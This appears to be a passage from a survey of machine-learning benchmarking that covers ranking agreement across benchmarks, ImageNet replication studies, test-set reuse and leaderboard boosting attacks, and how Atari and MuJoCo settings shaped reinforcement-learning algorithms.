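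According to Koch and Peterson, this variety survived because the methods were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time, and because reviewers still valued other qualities, such as being easy to explain. Deep learning pulled ahead when researchers gained access to GPUs and much larger datasets, which rival methods could not exploit as well. Large technology companies then invested in it. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

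So cheaper computing could have caused much of the shift even if researchers had judged methods differently. Benchmarks may still have sped it up by making deep learning's advantage obvious and giving researchers less reason to work on anything else. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint with a similar argument, describes influence in both directions, with benchmarks rewarding deep learning's accuracy and the difficulty of understanding deep networks making it harder for reviewers to judge them by anything except their scores. Publication counts alone cannot separate these effects.

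### What reinforcement-learning papers contain

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, examined what kinds of experiments reinforcement-learning researchers run. They found 188 papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, with "reinforcement learning" in the title or keywords, and kept the 144 that were not mainly theoretical. A paper could contain several kinds of experiment.

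| Kind of experiment | Papers | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the performance of at least two methods | 131 | 91% |
| Changing settings or parts of a method to see how performance changes | 73 | 51% |
| Testing how an algorithm works | 51 | 35% |
| Illustrations or examples of behaviour | 49 | 34% |

Jordan and colleagues give an example of an experiment on how an algorithm works. Some agents receive a bonus reward for trying actions they have rarely taken before. They tested bonuses of different sizes in a small simulated building with four rooms and measured how varied the agent's behaviour became. A larger bonus made behaviour more varied, especially early in training, but with a very large one the agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had shrunk. Comparing final scores might have shown that one bonus worked better than another without showing why.

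The 91% shows how much researchers rely on comparing performance, which Jordan and colleagues consider a problem partly because reliable comparisons can require hundreds of runs. It does not show how much they rely on particular benchmarks, because the survey counted a comparison on a researcher's own task the same as one on Atari and did not record which tasks the papers used. The survey also covers only one conference in one year, so it cannot show a trend. Finding out whether researchers are using Atari and MuJoCo less would require listing the tasks in each paper and repeating the count over several years.

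### Are popular benchmarks better measuring instruments?

Researchers may concentrate on a few benchmarks because those are the best tests. InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, includes a small test of this explanation. The developers started with 44 candidate benchmarks and counted how many of 24 earlier model reports included each one. They then chose a suite of 23, favouring popular benchmarks but removing many that were noisy or nearly duplicated another. They compared this suite with one chosen only for popularity and with 5,000 drawn at random, all with the same number of benchmarks per subject.

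| Measure | InfiX AI's suite | Random suites: average (middle 90%) | Popularity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of reports using each benchmark | 11.0 | 9.1 (7.7–10.5) | 12.7 |
| Pairs of models the benchmarks can tell apart | 74.6% | 71.8% (67.7–75.8) | 71.9% |
| Agreement between two halves of a benchmark's questions | 0.883 | 0.866 (0.842–0.891) | 0.867 |
| Overlap between benchmarks (lower is better) | 0.349 | 0.376 (0.337–0.417) | 0.409 |
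| Spread between models' average scores | 1.82 | 1.69 (1.42–1.95) | 1.56 |
| Agreement with the ranking from all 44 candidates | 0.769 | 0.782 (0.615–0.923) | 0.667 |

The popular suite distinguished between models about as well as a typical random suite. It had more overlap, and its ranking of the models agreed less with the ranking from the full pool, but both results were within the range of the random suites. Popularity was therefore not a sign of quality here, though the popular suite was not clearly worse than the random ones.

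InfiX AI's own suite did better than the popular one on every measure of quality, but it too stayed within the random range on all of them. Its better scores are unsurprising, since the developers had used several of these measures to choose it. They also had an interest in the outcome because they used the suite to evaluate their own model. The candidates were all language-model tests, so the result may not apply to Atari or MuJoCo.

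The developers also kept four benchmarks that had failed their quality check, because they could not otherwise have compared their results with other companies'. Baack and colleagues had found two of the four, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, to be among the most widely used.

### What a causal study would need

We would expect researchers to concentrate on a few benchmarks if benchmarks steer research, but also if researchers merely choose what is convenient. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that people put test sets online for anyone to use, and popular ones attract millions of downloads. Using one of these is far easier than building a new one. Koch and colleagues point out that some datasets require medical records or recordings from self-driving cars, which few institutions have. They also think some concentration is healthy, because researchers need to study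 a benchmark closely to find out whether it is good.

Copying could concentrate use on a few datasets even if all were equally good and convenient. Suppose two equally good datasets have each appeared in one paper, and every later paper picks one of them at random, with odds proportional to past use. In the long run, the first dataset's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, so half the time one of the two ends up with more than three quarters of all use. Koch and colleagues suspect a similar "rich get richer" effect in real research.

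These explanations all concern why researchers choose a benchmark. The steering hypothesis also requires that this choice changes which algorithms they develop. To test this, a study would need a change in benchmark use that was unrelated to the cost of computing or to which algorithms were promising. It would also need a record of the algorithms people worked on before and after the change, ideally including those that failed, and a comparison group that the change did not affect.

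The withdrawal of a dataset might provide such a change. For example, MS-Celeb-1M was a popular face-recognition dataset until its creators withdrew it over privacy concerns, which presumably had little to do with which algorithms did well on it. Suppose the share of papers using a certain kind of network then fell from 60% to 45% among groups that had relied on the dataset, and from 55% to 50% among other groups. The estimated effect of the withdrawal would be the difference between the two declines, or 10 percentage points. This estimate would still be hard to interpret, because researchers also train networks on such datasets, and losing the training data could change their methods even if the test had no influence.

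A cleaner but much more expensive approach would assign research teams to different benchmarks at random, give them the same computing budget, and then run every algorithm they invent on all the benchmarks. If the same algorithms performed best on every benchmark, the choice of benchmark would have affected what each team worked on but made little difference to which algorithm the field should adopt.

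## Do algorithms keep their rank when the benchmark changes?

Anyone can score existing algorithms on a different benchmark and see whether they keep their order. This is the last step of an experiment that would first assign benchmarks to research teams at random, which would be expensive.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Many researchers use Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of algorithms and asks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings:

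τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For example, suppose the order of four algorithms is A, B, C, D on one benchmark and C, A, B, D on another.

1. Four algorithms form six pairs.
2. Four pairs (A and B, A and D, B and D, C and D) have the same order on both benchmarks. Two pairs (A and C, B and C) have changed places.
3. So τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33.

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and close to 0 on average for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.5 means the rankings agree on the order of three quarters of the pairs.

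A high τ does not guarantee that the same algorithm wins. If two rankings of 55 algorithms differ only in the order of the top two, one of the 1,485 pairs is reversed and τ is still 0.999. Two studies of the same scores can therefore reach different conclusions, with one finding the results unstable because it counts winners and the other finding them stable because it compares whole rankings.

### Changing the tasks in a suite

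Dehghani and colleagues recomputed model rankings for four benchmark suites to support their argument that benchmarks are a lottery. The table shows how well the ranking on a single task agreed with the overall ranking, and how many different models came first on at least one task.

| Suite | Models | Tasks | Average τ, single task and overall score | Different winners on single tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
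| SuperGLUE (language) | 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |
| VTAB (images) | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Long Range Arena (long inputs) | 11 | 5 | not given | 4 |
| RL Unplugged, Atari games | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | not given |
| RL Unplugged, simulated control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | not given |

SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. The 55 models were mainly Transformer variants. Across the 70 ways to choose four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

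Some models did badly whichever tasks the score included. In a closer comparison of about ten designs, two types of convolutional network never reached the top five. This is some evidence that a different choice of tasks would not have favoured convolutional language models, although SuperGLUE may be too similar to GLUE to settle the question.

VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, has three groups of tasks: ordinary photographs, images from specialist equipment such as satellites and microscopes, and questions about the layout of a scene. Of the 32 models tested, a different one scored highest in each group. On one task, judging distances in pictures of simple shapes, models that did well tended to have a low overall score. The models differed in size and training data as well as algorithm, so the results do not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

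Long Range Arena tests versions of the Transformer that can process long inputs efficiently. BigBird ranked first overall but not on any single task. The ordinary Transformer would have ranked first if the benchmark had left out the task of tracing a path through an image. The Sparse Transformer would have ranked first if the benchmark had instead left out ListOps, a task of working out nested operations on lists of numbers.

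RL Unplugged covers offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of earlier play. Dehghani and colleagues chose it because its results vary less between seeds than those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, so an average τ of 0.49 means that about five pairs had a different order on a typical Atari game than in the overall ranking. The overall ranking used the median human-normalised score across games. Using the mean changed the order, because a few games in which agents score far above humans, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean.

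It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement reflects real differences between the tasks. The analysis ignores random error in the scores, which lowers τ even if the true order is the same on every task. But each task also counts toward the overall score, which raises τ. Even if SuperGLUE's eight tasks were unrelated, the average τ would be about 0.23, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread.

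### New photographs for ImageNet

A much milder change is to keep the task and replace only the test examples. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny images. Most ImageNet papers report accuracy on the same 50,000 public photographs, which researchers had by then used for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether models had become fitted to those photographs.

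They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, then paid at least ten people per picture to judge whether it showed the right object. From the accepted pictures they chose 10,000 to match the originals in selection frequency (the share of people who accepted the label). Then they ran more than 60 existing models on the new pictures without further training.

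| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress, but the order of the models barely changed. A different model came first, but its accuracy was almost the same as the previous winner's on both sets of photographs.

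For ImageNet, a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

According to this formula, models with original accuracies of 80% and 75% would get 68.6% and 63.1% on the new photographs, so the better model's lead would grow from 5 points to about 5.5. On CIFAR-10, the slope was steeper, at 1.69. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, we would expect leads to shrink, because later models had been through more rounds of tuning and should have lost more accuracy.

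Recht and colleagues therefore suspected that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they made another test set from the pictures people had accepted most readily, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason why the new pictures could be harder despite the matching. Only about ten people judged each picture, so some pictures got a high selection frequency by luck. The Flickr candidates were on average less clear than ImageNet's pictures, so their high scores were more likely to be due to luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 people, they accepted 85.2% of the original labels on average and 80.7% of the new ones. After correcting for this bias, the researchers estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop remained unexplained,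 give or take 1.5 points.

### Why harder pictures need not change the order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall so far without changing the ranking. They present it as an illustration rather than the true explanation. Each model has a single level of skill, s, and each picture has a single level of difficulty. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

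accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For example, take two models with skills of 1.0 and 1.2, and pictures with σ = 1.

1. If the average difficulty is 0, the models get 76% and 80% of the pictures right.
2. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they get 64% and 69%.

Both models lose more than ten points, and the gap between them grows slightly, much as it did on ImageNet. This example assumes that one number can describe a model's skill. The more skilful model therefore has the advantage on every picture, and no change in difficulty can reverse the order. But if recognising dogs and judging distances require different skills, one model can be better at dogs and the other at distances.

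### How much harm does reusing a test set do?

These results were surprising because statistical theory allows for much worse ones. *Datasets* notes that researchers often use popular test sets for tens of thousands of evaluations, although textbooks advise them not to use the test data until the end.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) how someone could exploit a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Their method is called a boosting attack because it combines many weak guesses into a stronger one. Their experiment used 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers.

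1. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each gets about 50% right, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that scored above 50%, roughly 500 of them.
3. For each question, the attacker submits the answer that most of these lists give.

Each of the remaining lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final submission will get about 61% right on the leaderboard, but only 50% on new questions. With 4,000 random lists, the leaderboard score would be about 71%.

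The inflation is roughly proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it. Picking the best of 1,000 random lists would inflate the score by only about 2.6 points. The attack inflates it much more because it uses information from hundreds of earlier scores. Once k is much larger than n, a high score may be meaningless.

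Researchers do not normally submit random answers, but they read earlier results and build on whatever scored well. Several factors could explain why this has done little visible damage.

- Researchers mostly publish, and pay attention to, results that clearly beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt turned this habit into a rule for leaderboards, which they called the Ladder. It reveals a new score only if the score beats the old record by some margin. In their experiment, the boosting attack gained little against a leaderboard with this rule.
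- Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that this makes a test set last longer, both in theory and in experiments. A thousand similar models provide much less information about the hidden answers than a thousand independent guesses.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Dehghani and colleagues cite work showing that overfitting through repeated testing is much harder with many classes than with two.

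Recht and colleagues say their results offer little evidence for one explanation over another. They also cannot rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order unchanged. But the lack of damage from reuse does not seem unique to their two datasets. Dehghani and colleagues cite an analysis that also found no significant overfitting from reuse in classification contests on the website Kaggle.

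Testing models on new photographs of the same kind can show whether researchers have fitted their models to the old photographs, but not whether they have chosen designs that only suit that kind of photograph.

### ImageNot

Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built the dataset described in *ImageNot* to test whether researchers would have recognised the same advances if they had used a very different dataset in the 2010s.

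Like the ImageNet contest data, ImageNot has 1,000 classes with about 1,000 pictures each. Salaudeen and Hardt excluded ImageNet's classes and took pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They selected the pictures by using a language model to compare captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets look different enough that a neural network correctly identified which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

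Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch. To avoid tuning until the ImageNet order appeared, they gave every design the same tuning budget and fixed the rules in advance. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

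This is strong evidence that the major advances of the ImageNet era did not depend on ImageNet's particular photographs, classes or careful labels, but it is weaker evidence about small advances. On CIFAR-10, where Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design three times, the error bars of most of the best designs overlapped. When they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test pictures, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both ImageNet and ImageNot.

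### Moving to other image tasks

ImageNot still consists of web pictures in 1,000 classes. Researchers who used more varied datasets have found much less agreement.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 image datasets other than ImageNet, including sets of birds, cars and textures. They mostly used transfer learning, which means training a network on one dataset and then adapting it to another. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the average result on the other datasets was 0.96 when they retrained the whole network on the new task. It fell to 0.55 when they skipped ImageNet and trained each design from scratch. In that case it was 0.86 for the larger datasets but only 0.29 for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Much of the agreement may therefore have come from what the networks learned from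 ImageNet's pictures rather than from their designs. Averaging over 12 datasets also hides changes in the networks' ranking on individual datasets.

Kornblith and colleagues found that tuning that improves results on one benchmark can worsen them on others. Some training settings, including one that makes the network's predictions less confident, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But when the researchers froze the trained network and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, these settings lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst.

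Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, generated 500 convolutional networks with random widths and depths instead of using famous designs. They trained each network from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which also runs from −1 to 1 but is calculated from the algorithms' positions in each ranking rather than by counting pairs.

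| Dataset | Classes | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with a version of ImageNet that has a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

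The networks that did best on ImageNet tended to do worse than average on power lines and natural scenes. We can learn little from the result for concrete, since almost every network was at least 99.5% accurate.

The number of classes explains part of the pattern. Tuggener and colleagues made smaller versions of ImageNet by deleting classes at random. With only two classes left, the ranking of the 500 networks was almost unrelated to their ranking on the full dataset. Comparing each dataset with the ImageNet version that had the most similar number of classes raised the average ρ from 0.19 to 0.51. Depth also mattered, as the best networks for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer.

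These results seem to contradict ImageNot, especially for CIFAR-10, where the famous designs kept roughly the same order as on ImageNet. But the famous designs span a decade of improvements, including large increases in size, while Tuggener and colleagues' networks all used the same basic building block and about the same amount of computation. Their networks differed in much smaller ways, and which of these differences help seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

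Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 datasets in the earlier transfer study consisted of pictures from the web. They chose six datasets collected for practical purposes and adapted 19 networks to each, with extensive tuning. Among networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of 0.29 points on a task about proteins in cells and 0.11 points on identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On the other four datasets, which involved eye disease, skin cancer, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images, the gain was at most 0.05 points.

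On the eye-disease task, at least, there was still room to improve, so the plateau doesn't just mean that the task had become too easy. The best entry in a public contest scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues raised ResNet-50's score to 0.896 by using larger images, more data and more varied training pictures. ResNet-152, a deeper version that does better on ImageNet, did no better here, scoring 0.890 with similar changes.

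The pattern is similar for more recent models that link images with text. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways to choose among these models and finds that their ImageNet ranking does not show how their order changes on other datasets. This failure is clearest on tasks with unusual images and on tasks other than classification.

### Which changes preserve the order?

Algorithms mostly keep their rank on new examples of the same task, even harder ones. They also mostly keep it on a new dataset with the same format, if they differ as much as AlexNet and ConvNeXt. Recht and colleagues' model suggests this is because one kind of skill probably explains most of the differences in these comparisons. Changing the number of classes, the source of the images or the task itself can reward different skills and thus change the ranking.

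Algorithms with similar performance can swap ranks under any of these conditions. Suppose two classifiers differ by 0.4 percentage points in true accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of pictures. On a new test set of 10,000 pictures, the measured difference has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, so the worse classifier will score higher about 10% of the time. If the true difference is only 0.1 points, this will happen about 38% of the time. If it is 3 points, this will practically never happen.

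Label errors, too, matter most for close competitors. Dehghani and colleagues cite an estimate that 6% of the labels in ImageNet's public test set are wrong, and that correcting them changes the order mainly among models with similar scores. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a new set of labels for the same pictures. Accuracy on the old labels predicted accuracy on the new ones well for the weaker half of the models, but less well for the best.

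*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) separates real changes in rank from noise. It ranks 16 image-text models (120 pairs) by how much of their performance they retain in a harder test with misleading image-text pairs. Three ways of measuring retention produced rankings whose pairwise correlations (τ) ranged from 0.35 to 0.67. Across the three comparisons, only 7 of 90 reversals in the order of two models were statistically reliable, and none of the 7 involved models from different families. When one of the models' original scores was compared with retention, at least 26 of 92 reversals were reliable, all between models from different families. A low τ between similar measures can therefore come mostly from noise, but measures of different properties can produce real reversals.

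A benchmark, then, probably changes which algorithm a field adopts only if the candidates perform similarly or the tasks require different skills. Both conditions seem plausible in reinforcement learning, where many new algorithms are small changes to DQN or PPO and a suite such as Atari contains dozens of different games. Researchers can generate as many new episodes as they want, so they cannot run out of fresh test data as they can with photographs. But testing on more episodes of the same games cannot show whether an algorithm would also do well on other games.

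## How Atari and MuJoCo shaped reinforcement-learning algorithms

According to Farebrother and Castro, researchers split into two groups because Atari has a fixed set of commands and MuJoCo has continuous actions. Those working on Q-learning methods, such as DQN and Rainbow, concentrated on Atari, while those working on methods with a separate policy, such as TRPO, PPO and SAC, mostly used MuJoCo and similar robot simulations.

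To compare the two families on the same games, Farebrother and Castro gave Atari a continuous joystick. The agent sets the stick's angle and its distance from the centre, and a third number controls the fire button. Over 200 million frames, SAC scored far below DQN overall, although it did better on a few games, such as Asteroids and Bowling. Farebrother and Castro think this is most likely because other researchers had tuned DQN for Atari but had not tuned SAC for it. If so, the result is weak evidence about which family is better, but it suggests that years of work on one benchmark can raise an algorithm's scores on it considerably.

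### The standard Atari settings

Agents almost always play Atari games through software that changes what they see, which actions they can take and what reward they receive. Several of these changes come from Mnih and colleagues' work on DQN, and later researchers adopted them.

| Setting | Problem it solves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skipping: each action lasts four frames | Fewer decisions make learning simpler and faster | Events that need a quicker reaction |
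| Frame pooling: the software merges the last two frames | Objects flicker, because games often drew them only in every other frame | The flicker itself |
| Frame stacking: the agent receives the last four images | A single image does not show which way things are moving | Anything that happened earlier |
| Reward clipping: every reward becomes a number from −1 to 1 | Scores differ so much between games that one learning rate would not suit them all | The size of a reward |
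| Reduced action sets: the software removes commands that do nothing new in a game | The agent has fewer actions to try | The work of finding out which commands matter |
| Life loss: a training episode ends when the agent loses a life | The agent can learn more easily that losing a life is bad | The rest of the game, which a player with lives left would continue |

With four-frame skipping, the four stacked images cover about 15 frames, or a quarter of a second. An agent that sees only these images has no record of an enemy that left the screen a second ago.

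Reward clipping can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent has time either to collect three coins worth 1 point each or to reach a treasure worth 1,000 points. After clipping, the coins are worth 3 points in total and the treasure is worth 1, so the agent learns to collect the coins. Researchers still report the unclipped score, which would be 3 instead of 1,000.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, tested how much such settings matter by training DQN with different values, using five seeds for each. The returns depended heavily on the number of skipped or stacked frames, on whether the agent used the full or reduced action set, and on whether episodes ended at the loss of a life or at the end of the game.

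Castro argues that skipping and stacking have an effect because the images do not contain the full state of the game. Researchers usually define their algorithms for problems in which the current state includes everything relevant to the next decision. On Atari, an algorithm may therefore score higher because it handles missing information better, even if its inventors designed it to improve something else.

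Software libraries differ in these settings. Castro found that, by default, Gymnasium and Dopamine continue a training episode after the agent loses a life, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it. Two people using different libraries could train DQN on Breakout with default settings and give it different tasks without noticing. Machado and colleagues had recommended years earlier that episodes end only when the game is over. They noted that the life-loss signal uses knowledge about particular games, and that other researchers had found it could make agents worse.

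Machado and colleagues also found that researchers measured training and scores in incompatible ways. Some trained each agent for a fixed number of episodes. In many games a good player survives longer, so an agent that improved early also got more practice. Others reported the score of the best policy found at any point in training, which hides later collapses. In Centipede, for example, a simple linear learner with hand-designed image features reached a high score and then lost most of it, while DQN's score was lower but steadier. Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the previous 100 training episodes at several points in training, such as after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

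Results also depend on which games researchers choose. Many test on only some of the roughly 60 games to save computing time, and they choose different ones. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several such subsets, using the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores). Which algorithm scored higher depended on the subset, even though Rainbow is DQN with six improvements. There are about 4.2 million ways to choose five games out of 57, so a researcher could easily pick a favourable set by accident. Castro mentions one remedy, a standard set of five games that other researchers selected statistically to predict results on the full suite.

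### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original ALE, a game always started in the same state, and the same sequence of commands always produced the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without using the screen.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they called the Brute:

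1. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has tried as a branch of a tree.
2. Because the game is deterministic, a single attempt reveals exactly how many points a branch yields.
3. It replays the best branch found so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one.

In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Such a method would be useless for most real problems, where exactly the same situation rarely occurs twice.

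Mnih and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation by making the agent wait for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. But the game is still deterministic after that, and in Freeway the wait has no effect. Another method is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random move can send the player over the edge.

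Machado and colleagues instead proposed sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action rather than carrying out the new one. This delays a new action by only a third of a frame on average, but a memorised sequence in which the action changes 20 times has a chance of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of playing out with its original timing.

They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions.

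| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost at least 62% of its score on every game, whereas DQN lost at most 11%. DQN had probably not relied much on memorisation in these games, so its results still stood, but a bad method lost the advantage it had on the benchmark. Sticky actions are now the default in the ALE.

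### Learning from two hours of play

For several years, most researchers trained Atari agents for up to 200 million frames. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, pointed out that people can learn these games in minutes. They suspected this was partly because people can predict what will happen, for example that a ball will roll or a bullet will destroy an alien. To test this idea, they limited training to 100,000 steps per game, which became the Atari 100k benchmark.

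Their algorithm, SimPLe, learns an imitation of the game and practises in it:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps.
2. A neural network uses the recorded play to learn to predict the next screen and reward.
3. The agent trains with PPO inside the predicted game, usually for 50 steps at a time, because prediction errors build up.
4. The program repeats the cycle 15 times.

On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many steps in the real environment as SimPLe to reach the same score, but other researchers soon matched SimPLe by retuning Rainbow for short training runs.

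Atari 100k limits the agent's experience but not its computation. SimPLe took about 15 million steps in its simulated games, roughly 150 for every real one. The benchmark therefore encourages researchers to develop methods that use more computation on each observation. For example, DrQ trains on altered copies of each screen, and SPR also learns to predict its own later representations of the game. EfficientZero V2 searches through possible futures before every move. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) calls it the benchmark's best performer at the time.

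Short runs are also convenient. Farebrother and Castro needed one to two hours for a 100k run and five to seven days for a run of 200 million frames. This convenience may have contributed as much to the benchmark's popularity as interest in human-like learning. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) already described Atari 100k as widely used, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports results for a new algorithm on the benchmark's 26 games.

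The length of training can decide whether an idea looks worth pursuing. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) tests gradually removing the smallest weights from an agent's network. This did not help on Atari 100k, but it helped significantly when the same agents trained for 40 million frames. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that using fewer stored steps in each update made little difference on Atari 100k but a much larger one after 30 million frames. Someone who tested only on Atari 100k would probably have abandoned both ideas.

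The reverse mistake is to assume that the best algorithm for long training is also the right baseline for short training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) criticises the original comparison of SimPLe with Rainbow for this. In one of the paper's own comparisons, the variants ranked in exactly the opposite order with fewer than 1,000 episodes as with up to 500,000. Researchers can check for this by training longer than the benchmark requires. Castro notes that the developers of BBF, a strong Atari 100k agent, did so to make sure it kept improving.

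### Simple policies on MuJoCo

On MuJoCo, researchers often credited deep neural networks with making simulated robots walk. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, asked how much of the network these tasks actually needed. They replaced it with a linear policy:

action = W × state + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, one per joint. HalfCheetah's state has 17 numbers and its action has six, so W has only 102 entries. A slightly richer version passes the state through a fixed set of random sine functions before applying the same kind of rule. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained both versions with a policy-gradient method and compared the final returns with published results for neural networks trained with TRPO.

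| Task | Linear policy | Random sine features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy came close to the network on most tasks, and the version with sine functions beat the network on five of six. The differences between the last two columns are often small, and Rajeswaran and colleagues averaged their learning curves over only three seeds, so the exact order means little. But the tasks clearly did not require a deep network.

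One reason is that the robots always start in nearly the same position, and in several tasks the episode ends if they fall, so a policy only has to work in the few situations that occur during a normal walk. When Rajeswaran and colleagues pushed a trained walker, it fell and could not get up. They then made the tasks harder, for example by sometimes starting the walker on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but walked less efficiently than the neural network. A policy with 500 sine functions did best. They concluded that the standard tasks could not show which type of policy was better for controlling robots.

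Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training method as well. Deep methods usually explore by varying individual actions. Augmented random search, or ARS, varies the weights of a linear policy instead:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Choose several random directions in which to change the weights.
3. For each direction, play one episode with the weights shifted slightly that way and another with them shifted the opposite way.
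4. Move the weights towards the shifts that earned higher returns, in proportion to the difference in return.
5. Repeat.

Augmented random search (ARS) adds a few practical steps to basic random search, such as putting all the numbers in the state on a similar scale and ignoring the least promising search directions. Mania and colleagues compared the highest average returns of ARS with published results for deep reinforcement-learning methods.

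| Task | Training steps | ARS | SAC | DDPG | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 1,250 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 | 6,500 | 1,800 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 800 |
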